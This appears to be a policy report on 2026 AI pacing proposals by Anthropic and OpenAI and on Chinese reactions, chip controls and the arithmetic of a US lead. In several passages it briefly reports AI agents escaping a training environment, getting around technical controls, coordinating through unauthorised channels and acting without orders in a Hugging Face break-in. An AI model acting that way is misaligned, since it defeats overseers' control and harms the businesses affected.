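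He also thinks a very large American lead could be dangerous in itself. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, on what might happen if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people. Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. Nobody can say how likely this scenario is, but it shows why an American slowdown backed by tighter chip controls might look threatening in Beijing. Officials there would see the controls immediately but would have to take the slowdown on trust.

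Bauschard is less convincing when he accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that a Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. Amodei lists loss of control as the first danger of a Chinese lead, and discusses military domination only for the case where Chinese projects keep control of their AI.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, and does not think any particular future for AI is inevitable. But he asks why the industry should police itself, and why anyone should trust Amodei with so much power. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public, with talk of a market worth $30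 trillion.

A slowdown can benefit the leading company, especially if the rules make it harder for others to catch up. Amodei may still be sincere, as Karpf is willing to suppose, but somebody other than Anthropic should decide what pace is safe. Amodei partly agrees, since he asked governments to require embedded evaluators and help set limits. Karpf's objection is stronger against Altman's suggestion that companies begin without waiting for legislation, although they can hardly do nothing while Congress debates.

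Leaving companies to set the pace of AI development creates a problem in dealing with China. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed on a limit, they could not promise the Chinese government that other American developers would respect it, or that the US government would not build a more powerful system for its own use. Only the US government could make those promises, and in September 2026 it showed little interest in slowing down.

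### Anthropic's second essay and the delayed training run

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what he wanted from legislators. The timing was partly political. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Parks (2026), in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*, noted that the issue could come to a head once they took control. Amodei proposed five elements for a law:

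- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess frontier models when they start training them or using them internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would look for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security dangers. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The arrangement that Anthropic had adopted voluntarily would become law.
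- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The law would prevent AI from taking over the whole job of building its successors.
- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would hold back models that passed capability thresholds without good enough safety and security.

By then Amodei preferred capability thresholds to a cap on compute, because thresholds reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that the power to block training is close to requiring a licence to train, and that this power was the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

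Anthropic also announced some restraint of its own, without asking American competitors or China to do the same. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks to make them safer. As a trial of the speed limit, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, which gives people a chance to examine each model before it helps build the next one.

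Amodei says little about China in the second essay. He restates the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and in a footnote he praises the White House for setting up the incident hotline. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection that China will catch up by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

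Those other ways include three bills. Amodei had already backed MATCH and OVERWATCH in June, and he now added the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. All three concern hardware, and none would offer China anything in return for slowing down.

Amodei's proposed law would not bind a company that trains its models in Hangzhou or Beijing. He offers his principles for use outside the United States too, so the Chinese government could in theory copy them, but he proposes no terms for the two countries to slow down together. He asks for no more on China in the second essay than in the first, but he now wants the law to require American companies to begin pacing before any agreement with Beijing exists.

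### OpenAI's limits on capability

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal later the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

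The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, an idea from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for industry-wide limits about a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the score is:

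perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model scores 8 if it gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, and 4 if it gives each a probability of one in four. Lower scores mean better prediction. OpenAI treats this measure as its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect what a model gains by reasoning step by step before it answers. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. But like Amodei, they could point to something their company had already done. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and says it did so "at a real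 competitive cost".

The proposal is addressed to labs and gives governments no role, so it requires nothing from Beijing. In September, by contrast, Altman had wanted the United States and China, or an international body, to oversee AI development together. The request to "every frontier lab" would cover DeepSeek and Moonshot if OpenAI means it literally. They have reason to hesitate, because a lab that is behind might accept a common ceiling set near OpenAI's current models but not a rule requiring every lab to satisfy American ideas of monitoring.

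Chinese open-weight models would be easier to check than OpenAI's own. Anyone who downloads the weights can run a model on an agreed set of texts and calculate its perplexity, without visiting the developer or asking permission. This would work only for models that a lab chose to publish, so outsiders could not tell from the scores whether it was keeping a stronger model to itself.

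## How Chinese officials and experts read the contrast

Chinese officials, newspapers and experts replied to Amodei's September essay within two days. Most treated his safety plan and his chip restrictions as a single policy aimed at China, and they said little about how OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI differ from Anthropic. But several, including some who strongly dislike him, accepted that the dangers he described are real.

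These people do not all have the same freedom to speak. The Chinese authorities have kept strict controls on the media, universities and online speech even as personal freedoms grew in other areas, as Bequelin points out in *Shooting the Suns* (2026). A ministry spokesman gives only the government's position. A state newspaper can choose its tone and arguments, but it will not contradict the government. A professor can safely say that AI is dangerous or that an American company is greedy, but could hardly agree in public with Amodei that the Communist Party is the actor to fear most. Agreement among Chinese experts about Anthropic's motives is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they could safely disagree. Their arguments may still be right, and readers can check most of them against what the companies wrote.

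### The ministries

On September 14 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow frontier AI, and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that all sides should help make AI open, inclusive and beneficial, and that confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance. Wu and Cao (2026) reported the exchange for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*.

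Guo also objected to what the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, translated as "fearmongering". The Chinese phrase literally means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". It could cover warnings about AI itself, but Guo was more likely objecting to talk of China as a threat, because the reporter had just quoted Amodei on the danger of a Chinese lead. The English translation sounds like a dismissal of the idea that people could lose control of AI, but Guo did not say whether such fears were exaggerated. He also did not say whether China would consider slowing down, which American researchers were keen to find out that autumn.

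China's Ministry of State Security had recently sounded more worried. ABC News reported that its head had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage "AI security risks". The Chinese word for security also means safety, so the phrase could cover anything from foreign spying to an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

The commerce ministry was responding to the US government, not to Amodei, when it accused the US of technological hegemony. Stan reported that the ministry had called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026) shows that the ministry made the remark on September 9, three days before he published the essay, in response to an advisory on distillation from three American security agencies.

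In that statement, the ministry complained that Washington had tied the interests of individual companies and investors to national security by publishing the advisory through its security agencies. Several Chinese experts made a similar argument about Anthropic a few days later.

### The "Cold War playbook"

The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from a Global Times commentary of September 13, which Beijing Daily reposted under a headline about America's "tech right". Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group and is known for its combative nationalism. The commentary likens Amodei's plan to "anti-involution", a Chinese term for curbing ruinous competition within an industry. It then argues that his real sequence is to cut China off from chips, widen the gap, and only then negotiate, on conditions, about slowing down together.

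That is a fair summary of the order in which Amodei would do things. But he stated it openly, so the writer is wrong to describe the restrictions as hidden in the text. The writer's accusation that Amodei is trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI is harder to support. Amodei's third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. The day after publishing, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). He wants China to take part, but only after democracies have agreed on the rules among themselves.

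The label "tech right" fits Anthropic badly. Earlier in the year, Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company" and barred it from federal contracts. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a survey of Chinese reactions to that dispute, found that social media users mainly thought it ironic that Washington considered Anthropic too woke to trust when Beijing considered it the most hawkish of the AI companies.

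The commentary accepts that rapid progress in AI has brought a risk of losing control, which all of humanity shares, and argues that shutting China out would increase that risk. The argument has some force, since Chinese developers train frontier models and publish many of them, and rules they ignore would leave a large part of the field uncovered.

Hu Xijin, a commentator who edited Global Times until 2021, published his own attack the same day. He can speak more freely than a spokesman, but only within limits, and his social media accounts went silent for about three months in 2024 after he commented on the party's economic policy. *胡锡进：美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (2026) focuses on the word "pacing". Hu translated it with a term that means setting a speed rather than reducing it, and took it to mean, among other things, that Americans would set the rhythm and everyone else would follow.

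This reading of the English word is strained, because Amodei was plainly asking American companies to go more slowly, but the worry about who decides is close to Karpf's objection that Anthropic should not choose the pace for everybody. Hu also read the essay alongside other American statements. He wrote that a deputy director of the CIA had called Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for espionage, and that a former White House official had discussed bombing Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching human-level AI first. Neither man speaks for Anthropic, but Chinese readers saw Amodei's proposal in the same week as such statements and understandably grouped them together.

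Hu also argued that American AI has an enormous brain and a feeble body, while China is using AI in banks, factories, power grids and hospitals. He said China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025. The number of chatbot users is an imperfect measure of how widely an economy uses AI, however. Jeffrey Ding also thinks that adoption matters more than having the best model, but he doubts that China will adopt AI faster than the United States.

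### Three arguments about motive

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes three experts who spoke to the paper the day after the essay appeared. They made three distinct arguments, but a state newspaper chose the experts and their remarks, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion.

Xiang Ligang, a veteran commentator on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's position contradictory. Xiang said Amodei admits that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, yet tries to slow China's development by restricting its access to chips, computing power and models. The description is accurate. The paper counted 12 mentions of China in the essay, and reports that Amodei believes his measures would hold China back enough for the American lead to grow considerably within three to five years. He would also want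 Beijing to hold back its own AI during those years, so China would be agreeing to slow down while falling further behind.

Few governments would find that offer attractive, but it is consistent, because a country can try to limit a rival's power and still want its help in avoiding a disaster that would hurt both. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that China and the United States each want "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them", so Amodei is not alone in having mixed motives. Xiang's complaint also applies to OpenAI, which wants America to keep its lead while its chief executive proposes that nobody should pull far ahead.

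Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect Anthropic's market advantage. She said Chinese open-source models are challenging the company's closed ones on cost, performance and popularity with developers.

Anthropic does compete with Chinese developers, and it has admitted part of this. Chhabra told senators in December 2025 that the company did not want its models to help Chinese platforms win customers. But the dates do not fit the idea that competition explains the whole policy. Amodei proposed blocking adversaries' access to chips in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese open models a serious commercial threat. And in July 2026 he opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, against his company's commercial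 interest. Anthropic certainly has the interest Xiao identified, and that interest may later have made the policy more attractive to the company, but it probably did not produce the policy.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (AI for robots and other machines) at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, made the most general argument of the three. He said technology companies gain in the short term from making AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will determine national security and the future of civilisation, he argued, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. Politicians then give it more attention, new competitors find it harder to enter the market, and investors value it more highly.

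Liu's account fits much of what the American companies have written. OpenAI sells "democratic AI" to governments, and Anthropic told senators that the race was America's to lose. But Washington's attention has also hurt Anthropic, as the supply chain designation and the export directive showed. If Anthropic had mainly wanted official favour, it might have chosen a less dangerous subject.

A company would say that AI matters to national security whether it sincerely feared the danger or was exaggerating it, and either way it would become more valuable if people believed it. Liu's argument is therefore a reason to discount what AI companies say about their own importance, but readers cannot use it to work out which companies are sincere. Evidence from outside the companies' publicity is more useful here, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which damaged another business and embarrassed OpenAI.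 Liu himself said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

People outside China also suspect commercial motives. The Global Times article cited similar remarks that the BBC and The Atlantic had reported, including the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya's claim that Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

Chinese academics have made the argument at greater length. Li Ruixiang of Xiamen University thinks the American AI giants have become quasi-sovereign, with influence over every part of public policy, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. He wants China to keep private AI companies from overriding the public interest. His article appeared in Beijing Cultural Review, a journal widely read by Chinese intellectuals. An earlier article in the same journal, which ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*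 translates in part, accused right-wing investors such as Peter Thiel of playing up the rivalry with China to win export controls abroad and deregulation at home. Ding, who publishes ChinAI, found some of the earlier article's comparisons crude. They don't fit Anthropic, which wants the export controls but has asked for more regulation at home.

Amodei fears a Chinese lead largely because of what an authoritarian government could do with powerful AI, such as surveilling a whole population. Guo, Hu and the Global Times commentator do not address this concern, which is the part of his case that Chinese writers are least free to discuss. They may think it absurd, but they could not have published a response that conceded any of it.

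### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

In September, Chinese officials and commentators mostly treated the American executives as a group. The question to the foreign ministry named Altman and Musk alongside Amodei, and Guo did not distinguish between them in his answer. The Global Times commentator presented Altman and Musk as Amodei's supporters. In his first column, Hu was amazed that three men known for hating each other had taken the same side on the same day, though he gave Musk some credit for warning Americans about their electricity shortage.

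A day later Hu did distinguish Amodei from Altman. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), he called Amodei the most anti-China figure in American AI and wrote that "even Altman" had not publicly attacked Chinese open-source models. Whatever Altman himself has said, this understates the opposition from OpenAI, which asked the White House in March 2025 to ban some Chinese models and in February 2026 accused DeepSeek of copying. Hu was comparing the two men's hostility to China and did not suggest that Altman cares more about safety.

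The commerce ministry had made a similar distinction in July, when American officials were threatening sanctions over distillation. It urged Washington to listen to "objective, rational voices" in both countries' industries (商务部, 2026). It mentioned nearly 200 American start-ups that wanted to keep their access to Chinese open models, as well as some large multinationals, apparently referring to the open-weights letter. OpenAI had signed that letter and Anthropic had not, so the ministry seemed to count OpenAI among the rational voices despite the company's complaints about DeepSeek. When OpenAI's finance chief questioned the security of Chinese models in October, Global Times criticised the company too.

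These reactions hardly mention Hassabis. He also backed the call for pacing, but he does not appear in either of Hu's columns or in the Global Times commentary. The approving headline in IT之家 in December is friendlier than anything these writers published about Amodei, though one headline is weak evidence of his reputation in China. He may get milder treatment because he writes mainly about standards and has not campaigned for chip controls, even though his proposed American testing body would apply to Chinese models.

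On this evidence, Chinese officials and commentators care more about whether an American company wants to restrict China than about whether it thinks AI could escape human control.

### Chinese readers who believe the warnings

Hu changed his mind about Amodei's sincerity. On September 13 he wrote that Amodei had certainly not suddenly awakened to a responsibility towards humanity. The next day he wrote that he believed Amodei did want to remove the danger by slowing down. He described the essay as an attempt to kill two birds with one stone, because the slowdown would reduce the risk of losing control and the restrictions would hold back a competitor.

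Hu had apparently been arguing with friends about the proposal. He wrote that some people in Chinese technology circles had followed Amodei's reasoning and seen it as a way of protecting humanity, and that he respected them. Almost everyone he had met who used OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, had installed it on a separate computer so that it could not read their private files or steal their bank passwords. He thought the same kind of danger had become serious enough inside Anthropic and OpenAI to force Amodei to speak. But he still objected that Washington could turn even a sincere slowdown into a weapon, because AI still operates inside geopolitics.

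State media had taken the Hugging Face break-in seriously before Amodei wrote about it. ChinaTalk found that Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published a detailed report on August 29. The report treated the break-in as a warning that powerful agents can already get around technical controls, coordinate through unauthorised channels and do dangerous things that nobody ordered. It did not dismiss the danger as hype, although an American failure was an easy subject for a Chinese newspaper.

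The next day Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster, published a long attack on Anthropic that also acknowledged that the company was sincere. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) opened with Amodei's hopes for curing diseases and ending poverty and praised Anthropic's technical strength. It then asked how a company convinced it was saving humanity had come to stand for overreach, surveillance and hegemony.

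Part of the answer concerned Claude Code, a programming tool that China's industry ministry had accused of sending users' locations and identifying details to remote servers without their consent. The complaint had some basis. According to an article that ChinAI summarises, Anthropic had quietly added code to the April 2026 release to identify Chinese users, and removed it about three months later, after people had discovered it. Anthropic was presumably trying to enforce its ban on Chinese customers, but putting secret code in a tool that programmers trust with their work was a poor way to do it. It also gave Chinese officials a better security argument than before.

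Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese frontier company DeepSeek, published a personal reaction on his blog on September 13. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates the post at length. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on a chip, and he expected AI to match him within six months to a year. He kept working because he thought other companies would build the systems that would end his career even if he stopped. Amodei gives much the same reason for not pausing while China carries on.

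Liu imagined two futures. In one, AI raises everyone's standard of living. In the other, a few companies control most resources and keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He trusted neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to avoid the second. He also compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

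Liu called his first future communism, then stopped, saying he might not get past the censors if he went on. He evidently considered that subject riskier than comparing an American company to the Nazis, which he also did. Despite this self-censorship, the post reads like his own opinion. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked him to take it down. Several Chinese outlets covered it sympathetically, and most of the comments that Zhang read supported him.

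Zhang thinks many Chinese observers find it hard to believe how strongly some Americans hold their views. Political analysts in Beijing look at company accounts and opinion polls to explain what American executives do, and they often expect to find a coordinated plan against China. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang told a Chinese man who works closely with researchers that Amodei believes in democracy, expects AI to bring immense power, and therefore wants democracies to have it first. The man asked whether that was really his whole reason.

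If Zhang is right, better explanations from Anthropic would not help much. Chinese engineers used to assume that they and their American colleagues shared hopes for technology and a practical interest in business. Those who now accept that Amodei is sincere about democracy do not necessarily like him any better, because his position includes keeping their employers behind.

### Yao Shunyu's resignation

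Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who studied at Tsinghua and Stanford, had judged Anthropic as an employee. He joined on October 1, 2024, and worked on research for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He resigned on September 19, 2025, and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. English readers can easily confuse him with another well-known AI researcher who has the same romanised name and birth year, and who left OpenAI and returned to China.

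In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of his decision to strong disagreement with what he called Anthropic's "anti-china statements", above all a recent announcement that described China as an "adversarial nation". He did not name the announcement, but Anthropic had extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies earlier that month, so he probably meant that announcement. He wrote that the other 60% was more complicated and that he could not explain it because most of it involved confidential information.

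His account is milder than the story that grew out of it. He believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with the statement about China, and he still recommended the company as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI. He did not mention its safety work.

Chinese media have told the story in different ways. DoNews' summary, *姚顺宇*, puts Yao's opposition to the anti-China statements first and gives no proportions. Huxiu's *投资人开始堵姚顺宇* (2026) keeps the proportions but vaguely describes the 40% as "a fundamental disagreement over values". It focuses more on the investors who hoped Yao would start a company. Yao had said in an interview that he probably would not stay at Google for long, but by early November he had denied founding a company and said he still worked at Google.

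Yao's case suggests that wording matters, though it doesn't show how much. He left one American company that wanted democracies to lead in AI for another whose chief executive had publicly endorsed the same idea seven months earlier. The obvious difference is that Google had not called China an adversary or barred Chinese-owned customers on principle. But the undisclosed 60% of his reasons might have been enough to make him leave anyway. His former employer's confidentiality kept him from disclosing those reasons, which is a different limit from the one Chinese commentators faced.

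American companies could lose a lot of talent. According to 2025 figures cited by Huxiu, 57% of top AI researchers took their first degree at a Chinese university. Anthropic competes for these people with every other frontier company, and statements written for Washington reach them too. One public resignation does not show that many others feel the same way, and Yao himself thought his colleagues disagreed with the statements but stayed.

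Before he joined OpenAI, Amodei spent about a year at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company, where he worked on speech recognition for English and Mandarin. This does not appear to have played much part in the September debate, although it would seem an obvious starting point for explaining his views on China. Hu does not mention it in either column, although he accuses Amodei of having dark things in his heart. Global Times introduces Liu Shaoshan as a former colleague of Amodei, but uses him to explain the incentives of AI companies in general.

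### Do the chip controls work?

Officials in Beijing present China's progress as proof that American pressure is failing. In its July statement, the commerce ministry said that some Chinese models already led in areas such as front-end code, Kimi K3's strong point, and credited years of basic research and technological self-reliance. It also pointed out that Chinese and American models had performed very similarly, and took this as evidence against copying. Hu wrote more bluntly that reality had repeatedly shattered American hopes for the controls.

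Leaders at Chinese AI companies have described the controls differently. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese publication Waves in July 2024 that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to next-generation research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at less than 20%.

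Both men spoke before the strong Chinese releases of mid-2026. The Asia Society, an American organisation that studies the region, sent people to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Its *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the shortage of compute as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese labs still wanted more of the best chips, but they had reorganised their work to manage without them. Among other drawbacks, their engineers had to spend time adapting models to Chinese-made chips.

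The official account and the executives' account conflict less than they seem to, because the ministry talks about how good the finished models are, while the executives talk about what it takes to make them. The controls have failed if their aim was to keep China from building strong models, but the executives' complaints suggest some success if the aim was to slow Chinese development and make it more expensive. Hu makes both points in his second column, where he concedes that China's basic computing power is far below America's but says that its models are only three to six months behind.

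Both groups also have reasons to slant what they say. Officials want Washington to conclude that further controls are pointless. Executives can complain about chips without much political risk because the complaints support Beijing's demand to lift the controls, and complaining also gives them an excuse if their models disappoint. But American supporters of the controls now quote these complaints as evidence that the policy works, as Anthropic did in May, which may make Chinese executives more careful about repeating them.

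Several Chinese participants in Shanghai told the Asia Society that tariffs had faded as a concern, and that their main grievance was now export controls and the American trade blacklist. As a gesture of goodwill, they most often asked for Chinese companies to be removed from that list, which they described as a small concession for Washington that would be highly symbolic in Beijing. Their complaints suggest that the controls are doing some harm. Yet Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they can now buy under licence. If Bessent is right that this is because China wants to build its own, Beijing would rather accept a shortage for some years than keep depending on Nvidia.

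## Can safety warnings and competition be reconciled?

The main Western AI developers do not fit on a single scale from hostile to friendly towards China. The table gives each company's answers to the six questions as of early December 2026. "Unknown" means the company has no clear public position or known practice. Many of the entries for Google DeepMind and xAI rest on what one executive has said.

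| Company | Chip sales to China | Chinese access to its models | Copying and open weights | Contact between researchers | Agreements between governments | Race framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ban them and close the gaps | Blocks users in China and Chinese-owned firms anywhere | Closed weights; acts against distillation; opposes a ban on open models | Joins talks; refused access to Mythos | Wants safety cooperation, with chip controls kept | Strong in 2025, softer since May 2026 |
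| OpenAI | Keep China behind; ease exports to other countries | Blocks users in China | Mostly closed; accuses DeepSeek of distillation; signed the open-weights letter | Joins talks | Altman proposes shared limits and joint oversight | Varies with the audience |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown | No known ban on Chinese-owned customers | Mostly closed; Google shares information on distillation and signed the letter | Joins discussions | Hassabis wants international minimum standards | Wants democracies to lead, but fears a race |
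| Microsoft | Keep controls; certify data centres abroad | Has sold OpenAI's models to businesses in China | Hosts DeepSeek's R1; signed the letter | Runs a laboratory in Beijing | Supports standards in general terms | A race for customers |
| Meta | Unclear | Anyone can download its open models | Publishes some weights; signed the letter | Unknown | Unknown | American open models should be the world standard |
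| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Musk says it partly used OpenAI's technology | Unknown | Musk wants China included | Mostly a shared danger |
| Mistral | Unknown | Anyone can download its open models | Publishes many weights | Unknown | Signed the Paris Call, which does not mention China | Denies that China lags |

Meta's position on chip exports is unclear. In an August 2026 memo, Zuckerberg favoured "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But a trade group representing Meta, Amazon and Microsoft has resisted tighter export controls, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

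Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all competing to build AI that they warn could cause a catastrophe. People who defend doing both usually make one of three arguments: that a lead allows time for caution, that it gives the United States bargaining power, or that rivals can agree on dangers they share.

### How much caution a lead can buy

Some simple arithmetic helps in judging the claim that a lead buys time. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, meaning that its rival needs L months to get to where the leader is now. The leader then slows to a fraction s of its rival's speed for T months. During that time the rival makes T months of progress and the leader makes only sT, so:

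remaining lead = L − (1 − s)T

If the leader works at half speed for a year while its rival continues at full speed, a 6-month lead vanishes and an 18-month lead falls to 12 months. These numbers are illustrative, but they make Amodei's rule about slowing down more precise. Working at a fraction s of full speed for a time T delays the leader by (1 − s)T, and the rival moves ahead once this delay exceeds the original lead, L. Stopping completely for six months uses up as much of the lead as working at half speed for twelve.

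The shortest delay Amodei hopes for, a year, would probably be longer than the lead Anthropic estimated in May 2026. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to have in 2028 would cover a one-year delay, but if the lead were only 12 months, the delay would use up all of it.

Bauschard also raises questions that a single number for the lead can't answer, such as whether the advantage works outside benchmarks, whether a country can deploy it at scale, and whether it will disappear with the next model release. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that it usually will disappear because AI capabilities spread so quickly. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Benchmark scores cannot be converted into months of lead, and American models are still ahead, so his figures show that leads are short but not that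 they are worthless.

The case for extra time is strong. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if companies develop AI twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match the most capable people at any mental task.) The paper also argues that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop. A test that finds a model dangerous achieves little if competition prevents the company from holding the model back.

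Someone also has to decide to use the lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that he assumed an American government would want to do this, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would be aligned. They add that he seems to have assumed China would not go to war to prevent an American monopoly. Anthropic began using some of its lead in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, but its American competitors had not agreed to match the delay.

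### When the rival's speed can change

Chinese labs learn partly from American models, so an American slowdown would give them less to learn from. The calculations so far leave this out and keep the rival's speed constant. If a share c of the leader's slowdown passes through to the rival, the rival's speed falls to 1 − c(1 − s), and the remaining lead becomes L − (1 − c)(1 − s)T. For example, if half of the slowdown passes through, a leader that works at half speed for a year loses three months of a 6-month lead instead of all six.

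This is awkward for people who want both to stop distillation and to keep racing. If copying is the core of Chinese AI development, as three American security agencies claimed in September, then c is high and the United States could slow down without losing much of its lead. If Toner and Lambert are right that copying is a useful shortcut but not the main cause of Chinese progress, it would lose more. The rival might also react for reasons unrelated to copying, speeding up if it saw a chance to overtake or easing off if it felt less threatened.

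In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) gives further reasons to think a slowdown might do little harm. Under the pacing he has in mind, labs might cap the compute they use for research but would continue to deploy AI. He argues that going as fast as possible has already slowed at least one company. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. Slower work might also give American labs time to protect their models from spies, which matters because a lead is not worth much if China could steal it overnight.

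Parrack's main argument concerns compute. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, between others' estimates of 7-to-1 and 11-to-1. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a lab run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers, but some work has to happen in sequence, so Parrack thinks the American lab's research might go about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5.

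If he is right, an American lab that halved its speed would still move at about 95% of its rival's speed. Over a year, a 6-month lead would shrink by less than three weeks. Parrack also considers how much AI each country could put to work. If China spent half of its one unit of compute on research and the United States matched that amount out of its nine units, China would have half a unit left for other uses and the United States would have eight and a half, 17 times as much.

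The figure of 1.9 does not fit recent history very well. If American labs had been working 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead would have grown by nearly eleven months a year, but it hardly changed between January 2025 and May 2026. Distillation and rented chips may partly explain why. Parrack's estimate also assumes that the two countries' models are equally capable, and it will become more relevant as AI does more of the research. Still, it is an estimate of what American labs might be able to do, which nobody has yet observed.

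He considers several ways the argument might fail. In one, China pools its compute but the United States cannot. Suppose four American companies each held a quarter of the country's nine units and one Chinese project held China's single unit. Each American company would then have 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project. By the same square-root rule, its research would go about 1.5 times as fast, so if it slowed to half speed, it would lose three months of its lead in a year. Antitrust law could therefore affect how cautious the United States can be without falling behind.

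Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad also make the ratio uncertain. Parekh calls data centres in Malaysia a key source of computing for China's leading AI companies, and an estimate that counts chips by the country where they are located would miss them. The November 2026 rule on remote access may make such counts more accurate, if officials enforce it well.

### Bargaining from ahead

The second argument is that a country gets better terms when it is ahead. Aschenbrenner put this most boldly, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him at length. He proposed that once it was clear the United States would win decisively, it would offer China a deal. China would accept limits on advanced AI, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. Anthropic's May 2026 paper has a milder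 version, in which a large American lead makes talks more productive.

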